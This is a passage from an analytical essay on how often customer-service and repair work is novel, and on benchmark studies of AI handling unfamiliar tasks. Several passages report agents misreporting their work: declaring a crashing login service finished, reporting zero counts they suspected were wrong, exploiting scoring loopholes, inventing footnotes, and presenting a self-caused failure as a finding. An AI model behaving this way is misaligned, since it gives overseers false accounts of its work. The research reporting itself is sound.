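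The researchers ran the method on about 110,000 tickets from each of four companies, in food delivery, social networking, gaming and e-commerce. It produced an average of 959 topics per company. New labels became much rarer within the first few thousand tickets.

Oliya and colleagues don't report how many topics appeared exactly once, but that number can't exceed the total number of topics. The Good-Turing estimate for an average company is therefore at most 959/110,000, or 0.9%. An older set of IT support tickets gives a similar limit. *Improving IT Support by Enhancing Incident Management Process with Multi-modal Analysis (2019)* used 712,320 tickets in 3,728 problem categories, so at most 0.5% of tickets could be alone in their category.

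These limits are far below the 20% of tickets that a careful analyst logs as new issues in Joslin's example. The main reason is probably that Zendesk's topics are broader than Joslin's categories. Zendesk uses its topics to find gaps in help pages, and a topic such as "app crashes at login" could cover a dozen faults with different solutions, each of which Joslin's system counts separately. Zendesk's system also shows the model existing labels before it writes a new one, which makes reuse more likely.

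Two reasonable ways of sorting tickets can also group many of them differently. On a smaller set of 4,000 tickets per company, the researchers compared Zendesk's system with a separate sorting by a stronger language model. Agreement ranged from 0.14 to 0.44 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 means identical groups.

A list of categories can also hide new kinds of case. In *Agentic Clustering (2026)*, a system sorting bank customers' messages had categories for forgotten PINs, blocked PINs and setting up a new PIN, but none for changing a working PIN. The system put these messages in the nearest category with low confidence, until a search found 40 of them and the system added a category. A request that appears 40 times is hardly novel, but a new one would be hidden in the same way. An analyst should therefore read the tickets that the software classified with the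 lowest confidence.

The same method would work for industrial mechanics if their repair logs described each fault and how they found it. A log that lists only parts would be misleading, because "replaced bearing" could describe a fault diagnosed in two minutes or one found after three days of checking the wrong places.

### Logs of AI use

AI companies have another large set of records, the conversations people have with their chatbots. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its model Claude to tasks in O\*NET, but the tasks that come up most often aren't necessarily the familiar part of an occupation.

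In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues did something similar with 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024. They separated what the user wanted to do from what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user is operating office equipment, while the AI is training someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the user's work activities and the AI's did not overlap at all. This distinction matters for customer service because a chatbot that answers the public is doing a representative's kind of work even if no representative is using it.

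Their "applicability score" for an occupation is a sum over its work activities, counting only those that make up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. Each activity adds its weight in the occupation, multiplied by the rate at which the AI completed the user's task and by the share of conversations in which the AI could do at least a moderate part of the activity. For example, an activity with a weight of 0.3, a completion rate of 80% and a share of 50% adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12. The researchers calculate the score once for users' goals and once for the AI's actions, then average the two.

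Sales, computing and office work rank near the top on this score. But Tomlinson and colleagues warn that usage data can't reliably show what fraction of work AI affects, because the answer depends heavily on the cutoff for counting an activity. One minus the score therefore can't be read as the share of work that is novel.

In a survey from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed American workers the ten most important activities for their occupation in O\*NET. Workers marked the ones they regularly did and the ones for which they used generative AI. The researchers used the answers to build adoption indexes, which give the share of people doing each task who use AI for it.

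They compared these survey results with chat logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the software that classifies chats has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so it assigns too many chats to generic activities. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. A customer service representative's chat about polishing a reply to an angry customer could easily end up in this category. The ten most common tasks make up 46–61% of use in the chat logs, compared with 22% in the survey.

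The survey better shows who uses AI for what, but adoption doesn't measure how familiar the work is either. Bick and colleagues find that clerical workers use AI less than exposure scores predict, and suggest privacy rules and limited technical skills as possible reasons. A representative may answer the same billing question forty times a day without AI because the company doesn't allow customers' details in a chatbot. For most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI for them, so even colleagues with very similar work differ in whether they use it.

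Heavy chatbot use can be a sign that work is unfamiliar to the person doing it. People have little reason to ask a chatbot about something they have done many times. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the AI assistant saved customer support agents the most time on topics they had rarely encountered. A mechanic might ask about an error code because they have never seen it, even if the AI's training data included the manual that explains it.

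## Tests of AI systems on unfamiliar problems

Even the rarest problems in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' support chats had thousands of precedents. To test premise 1, that AI does worse as problems become less like its past examples, researchers therefore need problems they know are unfamiliar to it. AI usually does worse on such problems, but the size of the drop differs greatly between systems, and on some tests it has nearly disappeared within months.

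### Levels of generalisation

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) ranks systems by how much novelty they can handle. The examples in the table apply these levels to customer service.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations that its programmers specified in full | A telephone menu that reads out an account balance |
| Local ("robustness") | New cases of a known task, within a range that its developers anticipated | A refund request in wording the system has never met |
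| Broad ("flexibility") | A wide category of tasks and settings, without further human help | A move to another retailer, with different software and policies |
| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | The first week of a kind of service that no company has sold before |

Chollet also distinguishes problems that are new only to the system from problems that are also new to its developers. Developers who know which problems to expect can prepare the system by writing rules or training it on similar cases, so any success is partly due to their foresight.

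To say how far a task goes beyond the training, Chollet compares the lengths of computer programs. Take the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and the shortest that is good enough on the test situations. Then

generalisation difficulty = H(test solution | training solution) / H(test solution)

where H(test solution) is the length of the second program, and H(test solution | training solution) is the length of what one would still have to write with the first program in hand. Suppose a program that handles next month's refund requests takes 1,000 lines. If someone with this month's program needs only 50 new lines, the difficulty is 0.05. If the company has replaced its whole refund policy and they need 900, it is 0.9. (The numbers are invented.)

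This is close to a formal version of Leake's test of how much one has to adapt an old solution. No general method can find the shortest program that does a job, so nobody can calculate the generalisation difficulty of a billing query, and researchers have to use cruder measures of distance.

### Why nearly everything lies outside the data

The most obvious measure of novelty, which works badly, counts a new case as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of past examples and as extrapolation if it falls outside. Each example is a point with one coordinate for every feature, and the convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, like a rubber band around nails in a board.

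Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 features, new cases almost never fall inside the convex hull of the examples. A case is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every example on at least one feature or weighted combination of features. The number of ways to be extreme grows with the number of features, and with hundreds of features a new case is nearly always extreme in at least one of them. If the points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new one is likely to fall inside the hull only when there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100.

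Balestriero and colleagues found the same with real photographs. A trained neural network describes each image with 512 numbers. When they kept only ten of these numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images, but this dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Networks of this kind classify new photographs well, so being outside the training data in this sense hardly predicts failure.

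Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the activity in a network's last hidden layer varies along only a few dimensions, and fewer in better networks. When the activity was compressed to those dimensions, most test cases fell inside the convex hull of the training examples. The same image can therefore be inside or outside the hull depending on how it is represented. The paper also concluded that being inside the hull is not the relevant criterion.

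This is the problem of grain again, in geometric form. It also limits Gans's picture of AI as a bridge, because a bridge has only one dimension, and in one dimension nearly every new task lies between two known ones. To call a case out-of-distribution, a researcher has to specify, before seeing the results, which features count and how to measure distance along them.

### How researchers make a problem unfamiliar

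Many researchers avoid measuring distance and instead construct problems that should be unfamiliar.

One method is to alter a known problem. A tester might change the refund limit in a familiar exercise from 30 days to 14 and see whether the AI still answers 30. Comparing scores on the original and altered versions shows how much the change lowered performance. But an alteration can make a problem harder as well as newer, in which case the drop in score reflects both.

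Testers can also use problems written after the AI's training data ended, which rules out memorised answers. But a recent problem may still be similar to older ones, as new exam questions often are. Such tests also become less reliable over time, because later models may have the questions in their training data.

A more demanding test puts the AI in an unfamiliar environment, where it has to learn how things work by trying actions. This resembles the first hour of working on a new fault, when nobody knows which of the usual fixes will help. These environments are often artificial, though, so success in them may not carry over to a workplace.

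### A familiar task in changed surroundings

In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (September 2026), Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues combined alteration with unfamiliar surroundings. They tested AI agents that work through a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer. The agents' jobs included processing files, repairing software and training small models.

The researchers built each pair of tasks from a job that an agent could already do:

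1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times, and has to succeed at least once.
2. Another copy of the model reads these attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as that a folder is writable or that a certain command exists.
3. The system changes the computer so that one of these assumptions is false. The instructions and the tests for success stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change.
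4. The pair is kept only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight new attempts without cheating.

In one task, the agent has to count the log file lines that contain words such as ERROR. The altered version stores the same text in a different encoding, which puts an invisible null byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. One agent distrusted its count of zero, inspected the raw file and decoded it. Another also found its zero counts suspicious, but repeated the search and reported them anyway. A customer service representative could make the same mistake by telling a caller that they have no account, when the search failed because new software requires the surname first.

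Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs from three collections, with five attempts at each task. They define the relative drop as

δ = (P_base − P_novel) / P_base

where P_base and P_novel are the success rates on the original and altered tasks. The table applies this formula to their scores on two of the collections.

| Model | Original tasks, Endless Terminals | Altered tasks, Endless Terminals | Relative drop | Relative drop, Terminal-Bench 2 |
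|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 34% | 39% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 19% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 63% | 52% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 51% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 63% | 67% |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks, as premise 1 predicts. The three weakest models lost at least half of their successes, and the other four lost far less. But a better score on the original tasks didn't always mean a smaller drop. In Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but twelve points lower on the altered ones. A company that chose a model by its score on familiar work could therefore get one that does worse than the alternative in a job with many surprises.

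The altered tasks are not quite novel in the sense relevant to the novelty share. Programmers have written about text encodings for decades, and an AI's training data must include plenty of advice on them. The agents' new challenge was to meet the problem without any hint of it in the instructions. When Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it, the agents recovered on average 72% of the performance they had lost. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to work out what was wrong. An AI can fail on a case that its record covers because it doesn't recognise which part applies.

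Models that recognised a change did not always adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its approach in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. The weaker models more often repeated a command that had already failed.

Training on altered tasks can reduce the drop. Singh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary tasks, and it then solved 57% of the original test tasks and 11% of the altered ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of other tasks, it solved 56% of the originals and 28% of the altered ones, and the relative drop fell from 80% to 51%. Some of this improvement may come from the model learning to expect a tampered computer, since the same system generated the changes for training and testing. On a second collection of tasks, the success rate on altered tasks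 rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%.

These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary surprise at work, because the system looked for changes that would make the original solution fail, and most workplace changes don't. But it also discarded every change that GPT-5.5 couldn't overcome even once in eight attempts, so the hardest surprises are missing. Singh and colleagues compared the models only with one another, so the drops don't show that a human technician would have done any better.

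### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems that neither it nor its developers have seen. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Version 3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

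*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that people can solve all of the games in version 3. The foundation designed both the puzzles and the games to require only very basic knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, which keeps the advantage of training on internet text fairly small.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
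| May 2025 | Version 2 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| November 2026 | Version 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| March 2026 (launch) | Version 3 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| September 2026 | Version 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | Version 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the launch scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

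Smaller systems have improved almost as fast. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% last year, and that anyone can run the winning programs offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. Its agents make a few moves to test a guess about a game's rules. They save confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, which they consult later. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

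At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% in the standard setup and 98.4% in the adapted setup, a difference that has little to do with novelty. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long histories so that they fit.

OpenAI had already noticed that much of an earlier model's apparent inability to handle new problems was a lack of memory. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solves all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A mechanic who forgot their reasoning every few minutes and had only a notepad to go by would also do badly with an unfamiliar machine.

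The standard setup is still useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms. The adapted setup is more relevant to a forecast about jobs, because an employer would use whatever settings work best.

A more serious objection is that the tests have become familiar. Developers have known the format of the grid puzzles for years, and some of the games in version 3 are public. Developers can train models on thousands of similar puzzles, so a hidden puzzle may now be a new example of a familiar type. In Chollet's terms, the test may now measure something closer to broad or even local generalisation than to extreme generalisation. This could explain some of the rise from 3% to 95.8%. It is a less convincing explanation for version 3, where each game has its own rules and the best score in the standard setup rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months.

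Employers would also prepare an AI for a job by training it on similar cases. If practice on some games makes a model good at games with other rules, practice on one company's recorded faults might make it better at handling faults that nobody has recorded.

### Open problems and recombined methods

The strongest evidence that a problem is new is that nobody has solved it. OpenAI mentions in the same article that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture by July 2026. The conjecture states that in any network of points and lines where no single line is the only connection between two parts, one can choose a collection of closed loops that together pass along every line exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s.

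OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

These results refute a strict version of premise 1, which says that AI fails wherever past examples run out. The conjecture was clearly a novel case, since experts had the whole record of past work and still failed to resolve it after decades of trying.

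Yet researchers who examine the methods AI agents use mostly find old ideas. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models three attempts at each of 36 long research and engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster or improving a machine-learning model. They kept each model's best attempt at each task, for a total of 252 solutions, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort these by type. They then checked by hand every solution it marked as novel.

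Only three of the 252 solutions went clearly beyond established approaches. Another 111 stacked several known techniques on top of a standard method, and 16 exploited a loophole in how the task was scored. The three novel solutions still used familiar components. In one, Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how each part of the picture was moving and shifting it accordingly.

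Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measured novelty as a distance. For each of six machine-learning tasks, they collected published human methods and described each as a list of choices, one for every component, or module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. An AI-designed method a is then as novel as its distance from the nearest human method h:

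d(a, H) = min over h in H of [number of modules in which a and h differ]

If an agent copies a published image classifier but prepares the images differently, the distance is 1. This measure specifies which features count and anyone can check them, a requirement that the convex hull did not meet.

The agents' methods stayed close to human ones. About 45% matched an existing design in every module, and another 28% differed in just one. Only 3.2% didn't fit the scheme of modules at all, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task. In 10 of 72 combinations of agent, task and reference material, the agent equalled or beat the best human result, but eight of the ten were on one task, classifying emotions in text. The scheme's definition of familiar is fairly generous, because Yang and colleagues added a new option to a module whenever an agent used one that no human had. About 5%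 of the agents' choices needed such an addition.

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. For each of ten data-science competitions, they compared agents' solutions with hundreds or thousands of public human solutions. A program found the closest human solutions, and GPT-5 rated how much the agent's approach differed from them on a scale from 0 to 4.

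| Whose solutions | Average novelty (0–4) |
|---|---|
| People with bronze medals | 0.29 |
| People with silver medals | 0.52 |
| People with gold medals | 0.74 |
| Agents using Qwen3-32B | 0.80–0.84 |
| Agents using GPT-5 | 1.42 |

The solutions from agents using GPT-5 were nearly twice as novel as those of the gold medallists, but only 21% of the agents' runs reached medal level. Among people, better solutions were also more novel.

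The studies disagree partly because they compared methods at different levels of detail. Yang and colleagues ignored minor differences in code and compared methods module by module, while Bhushan and colleagues asked a language model for an overall impression. The tasks and models also differed. In *InnoGym*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model as judge and, like Bhushan and colleagues, found that agents' novel methods often failed to improve on the best known results.

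Even the human gold medallists in the table averaged less than 1 out of 4, so most of their work must have been recombination too. Li and colleagues didn't examine human solutions to the same tasks, and Yang and colleagues don't report how often published human methods match earlier ones. Without such comparisons, a low rate of new ideas doesn't show that AI is less original than an ordinary engineer.

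These studies are also consistent with the mathematical results, because a problem can be new even if every technique in its solution is old. Zhang and colleagues, for example, define a solution's novelty as its distance from the nearest known solution to the same problem. An unsolved problem has no known solution, so they assign infinite novelty to any valid answer, even if all its techniques come from textbooks. The results on open problems therefore suggest that combining existing ideas can achieve much more than Howard's account implies.

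### Does cheap checking explain the difference?

AI may do so well in mathematics because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of claims about language models, expects new models to perform best on problems with verifiable answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If a computer can check every attempt, the researcher can discard the failures and keep the proof. Without a reliable check, the researcher wouldn't know which of the 500 attempts was right. In customer service, each failed attempt would also give a customer a wrong answer. Developers can use automatic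 checks in training too, by rewarding a model for every correct answer.

But checking can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested also got automatic scores and still mostly recombined known methods. The more likely reason is that known methods were enough. A program can always be made a little faster, most easily by combining standard tricks, but using tricks that others have already tried on an open conjecture earns no partial credit. The agents also had only 2 to 12 hours per task in one study and 24 hours in the other. Reports of solved conjectures seldom include how many others the same model tried and failed to solve.

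GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, so repeated guessing doesn't explain its results there either. ARC Prize attributes the model's success to compact descriptions of each game's rules, which it wrote in its own shorthand and used to plan ahead. Still, the games have fixed rules, and the model could experiment without harming anyone.

Checking also helps within a single attempt. In one of the tasks that Singh and colleagues altered, two runs of GPT-5.5 each built a login service. A hidden setting made the service crash when it started. One run started the program, read the error and fixed it, while the other confirmed that the file existed and reported the job finished. Some customer service work allows this sort of check. An AI can test whether a password reset worked before it replies, but not whether an apology will satisfy the customer.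 Novel cases that can't be checked this way should therefore stay difficult for longer.

### What carries over to occupations

All of these tests measure how well an AI system handles novelty, not how much novelty a job involves. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 would not change the novelty share of customer service, but it would change how much that share protects workers from automation.

The designs of these tests apply to occupations better than their scores do. A support centre could take 200 closed tickets and write a second version of each in which one assumption behind the original solution no longer holds. The recommended replacement might be out of stock, or the warranty database might have swapped the day and month in its dates. An AI system and some of the staff would handle both versions. The AI might resolve 80% of the originals and 60% of the altered tickets, a relative drop of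 25%. If experienced staff dropped from 85% to 55%, novelty would give them no advantage, even though the AI did get worse. Comparing the two groups would test the assumption that people are better at unfamiliar work, which most studies of AI agents leave untested.

There is less evidence for industrial mechanics, because nearly all of these tests take place on a screen. According to Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. The demonstrations include unscrewing a bottle cap, which is much simpler than dismantling a gearbox.

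Any estimate of tolerance should also be dated. In March 2026, Howard described language models as failing abruptly outside familiar material, and the leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September one of them had almost completed it. The mix of cases in an occupation rarely changes that fast, so a year-old estimate of its novelty share may still be roughly right even if an equally old estimate of how AI handles novel cases is badly out of date. However, models that score well on puzzles and proofs may not perform as well in an office. Epoch AI has looked for this gap by giving models samples of its own work.

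## Tests of AI systems on samples of real work

Epoch AI's test is one of several that take tasks from people's jobs and grade the results much as an employer would. Such tests could link novelty to occupations, because the same sample of work could show both how often new cases come up and how well AI handles them. But none of the main tests recorded how novel each task was. Their scores also vary widely. One model had matched industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval by February 2026, while a newer one completed only about 16% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index that July.

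### Tasks drawn from whole occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations, those with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They include customer service representatives but not industrial machinery mechanics. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote at least 30 tasks per occupation based on their own work, and matched them to O\*NET's task lists to cover each job broadly.

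For 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 later reached parity with the experts. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on that version in June 2026 with a score of 1932, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). The score only compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how often an expert would prefer Fable 5's work to a person's.

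GDPval covers little of what a customer service representative does. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that require personal data, a company's own software or communication between people, and a call about a double charge usually requires all three. Five tasks is also a small sample. If 12% of a representative's cases were novel, a random sample of five would contain none 53% of the time (0.88⁵).

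A team at MIT is testing far more of the economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from O\*NET's tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They wrote two instances of each task and gave each instance to five models. The project covers more than 40 models and 20,000 instances, and the first results use over 17,000 evaluations. People with experience of the job graded the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, and the researchers count 7 or above as a success.

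On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The newest models tested date from 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the success rate rises by 8–11 percentage points a year. At that pace, the best models would now succeed roughly 75–80% of the time.

Their main finding is that success falls only gently as tasks get longer. If T is the time a person needs and p is the chance of success, their fitted curve is

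ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.09 − 0.31 log₁₀(T)

If an AI system has a 60% chance of succeeding at a task, it has a 52% chance at a task ten times as long and a 45% chance at one a hundred times as long. If a task were instead a series of independent one-hour steps, each with a 60% chance of success, a ten-hour task would have a 0.6% chance.

This matters for novelty because a longer task gives the AI more chances to meet something unfamiliar. If unfamiliar situations often made it fail, success should fall much faster with task length than it does. Either the models handle most of these situations, or the tasks contain few of them. The second explanation is plausible, because the researchers kept only the instances that evaluators judged realistic and representative of the task. A case such as a customer account merged with a dead relative's is realistic but too unusual to be representative.

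Success also varies by type of job, from 47% in law to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, the group that includes industrial mechanics. The evaluations cover only work that is at least partly text, such as ordering parts or writing up a repair, and leave out dismantling machines, so the 73% figure doesn't mean that AI could do most of a mechanic's job.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger pieces of work. The researchers bought most of their material from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who provided the client's brief, the input files and the finished work from past projects. The index contains 240 projects, in fields including 3D animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

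Trained evaluators and subject experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. They agree with one another more than 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates this update to July 2026 and gives a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the current rate is probably higher.

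These projects don't correspond neatly to occupations. Mazeika and colleagues used Upwork's categories of work because O\*NET's fitted freelancing less well, and they excluded projects that involve physical work or dealing with people. The index therefore provides almost no information about customer service representatives or mechanics. It is more useful as evidence that an AI system can match experts on well-specified tasks of a few hours without being able to deliver a whole project.

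Low scores can also result from deliberately choosing hard tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026) report that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. They chose fields where the strongest models would be most valuable and left out others, such as real estate. They attribute some of the lost points to safety filters, which stop models from attempting certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Such a refusal would count as a failure even if the task was familiar.

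### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff, who know what an acceptable result looks like. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three tasks to AI agents: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The agents failed at all three. They did especially badly at copying the article, a tedious task that Ho had done many times. One agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

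Epoch turned this into a larger test in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

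The graders checked each task against a list of requirements that set out the standards Epoch applies to its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong and colleagues point out that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the tasks, because the models may have met the easier requirements. If an employee had submitted any of the results, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

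The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but its chart was still cluttered, unlike the simple one a human designer produced.

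Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

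Fable 5.2 could average 82% and still fail every task because passing a task requires meeting all its requirements. If a task had 20 requirements and the model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only 1.9% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting them all, it would need a 96.6% chance on each. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why a model can improve a great deal before an employer can stop checking its work, and why the remaining improvement could then matter very quickly.

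Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful, but the average then covers only work AI can't yet do, so it doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that is safe from automation.

### Novelty and other causes of failure

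An AI system could fail any of these tests for several reasons besides novelty. The features below can each make a task harder for AI, and all of them also occur in entirely familiar customer service cases.

| Feature | A familiar case that has it | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Checking a year of bills line by line | MIT: ten times the length lowers success from 60% to 52% |
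| Missing context | A refund on an order held in another system | GDPval: models do worse with less background |
| Many demands at once | One message with a return, a change of address and an unpaid credit | Epoch AI: models meet most requirements but never all |
| Unclear goal | Four rambling paragraphs with no request in them | Epoch AI: models do worse on open-ended tasks |

Length alone probably can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) puts the median time for GDPval's 220 open tasks at 2.34 hours, so the Index's median freelance project is about five times as long. On the MIT curve, making a task five times as long would lower the success rate from 50% to about 45%, still far above 16%. The types of work and grading standards also differ, and a client who commissions an animation wants every part of it to work.

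The recorded reasons for failure mostly describe the finished product. Scale AI, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, analysed hundreds of failed submissions from the first round. According to a commenter on *We tried to automate Epoch*, it found that 45.6% of failures were below professional quality and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. An unfinished video could result from an unfamiliar request or from an agent that lost track of its files.

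Epoch's examples suggest that much of the trouble doesn't come from novelty. Setting an answer limit too low is an ordinary mistake, and a careful researcher would notice that a fifth of the answers were blank. The model that produced the cluttered chart had plenty of past examples but missed what they had in common. Relying on a first attempt would cause problems in familiar work too. GPT-6.2 Astra completed every unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3 in the setup adapted for it, yet met only 65% of Epoch's requirements. The reuse of existing ideas is the finding that best fits premise 1, and it agrees with the earlier studies of agents' solutions.

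An older experiment shows even more directly that AI can fail where people find the work familiar. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 758 management consultants worked with or without GPT-4 in 2023. AI improved their work on a set of 18 tasks. But on a business problem that the researchers had chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60–71% of those who had it. Senior people at the firm had designed the problem to resemble the consultants' normal work. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the example shows why one can't infer from an AI's failure on a case that the case was novel for workers.

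The most systematic attempt to separate these causes is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa and colleagues scored software and research tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features each task had. These features tend to make real work harder than a test, and include a novel situation, a limited resource that the agent can use up, and a need to coordinate with others in real time.

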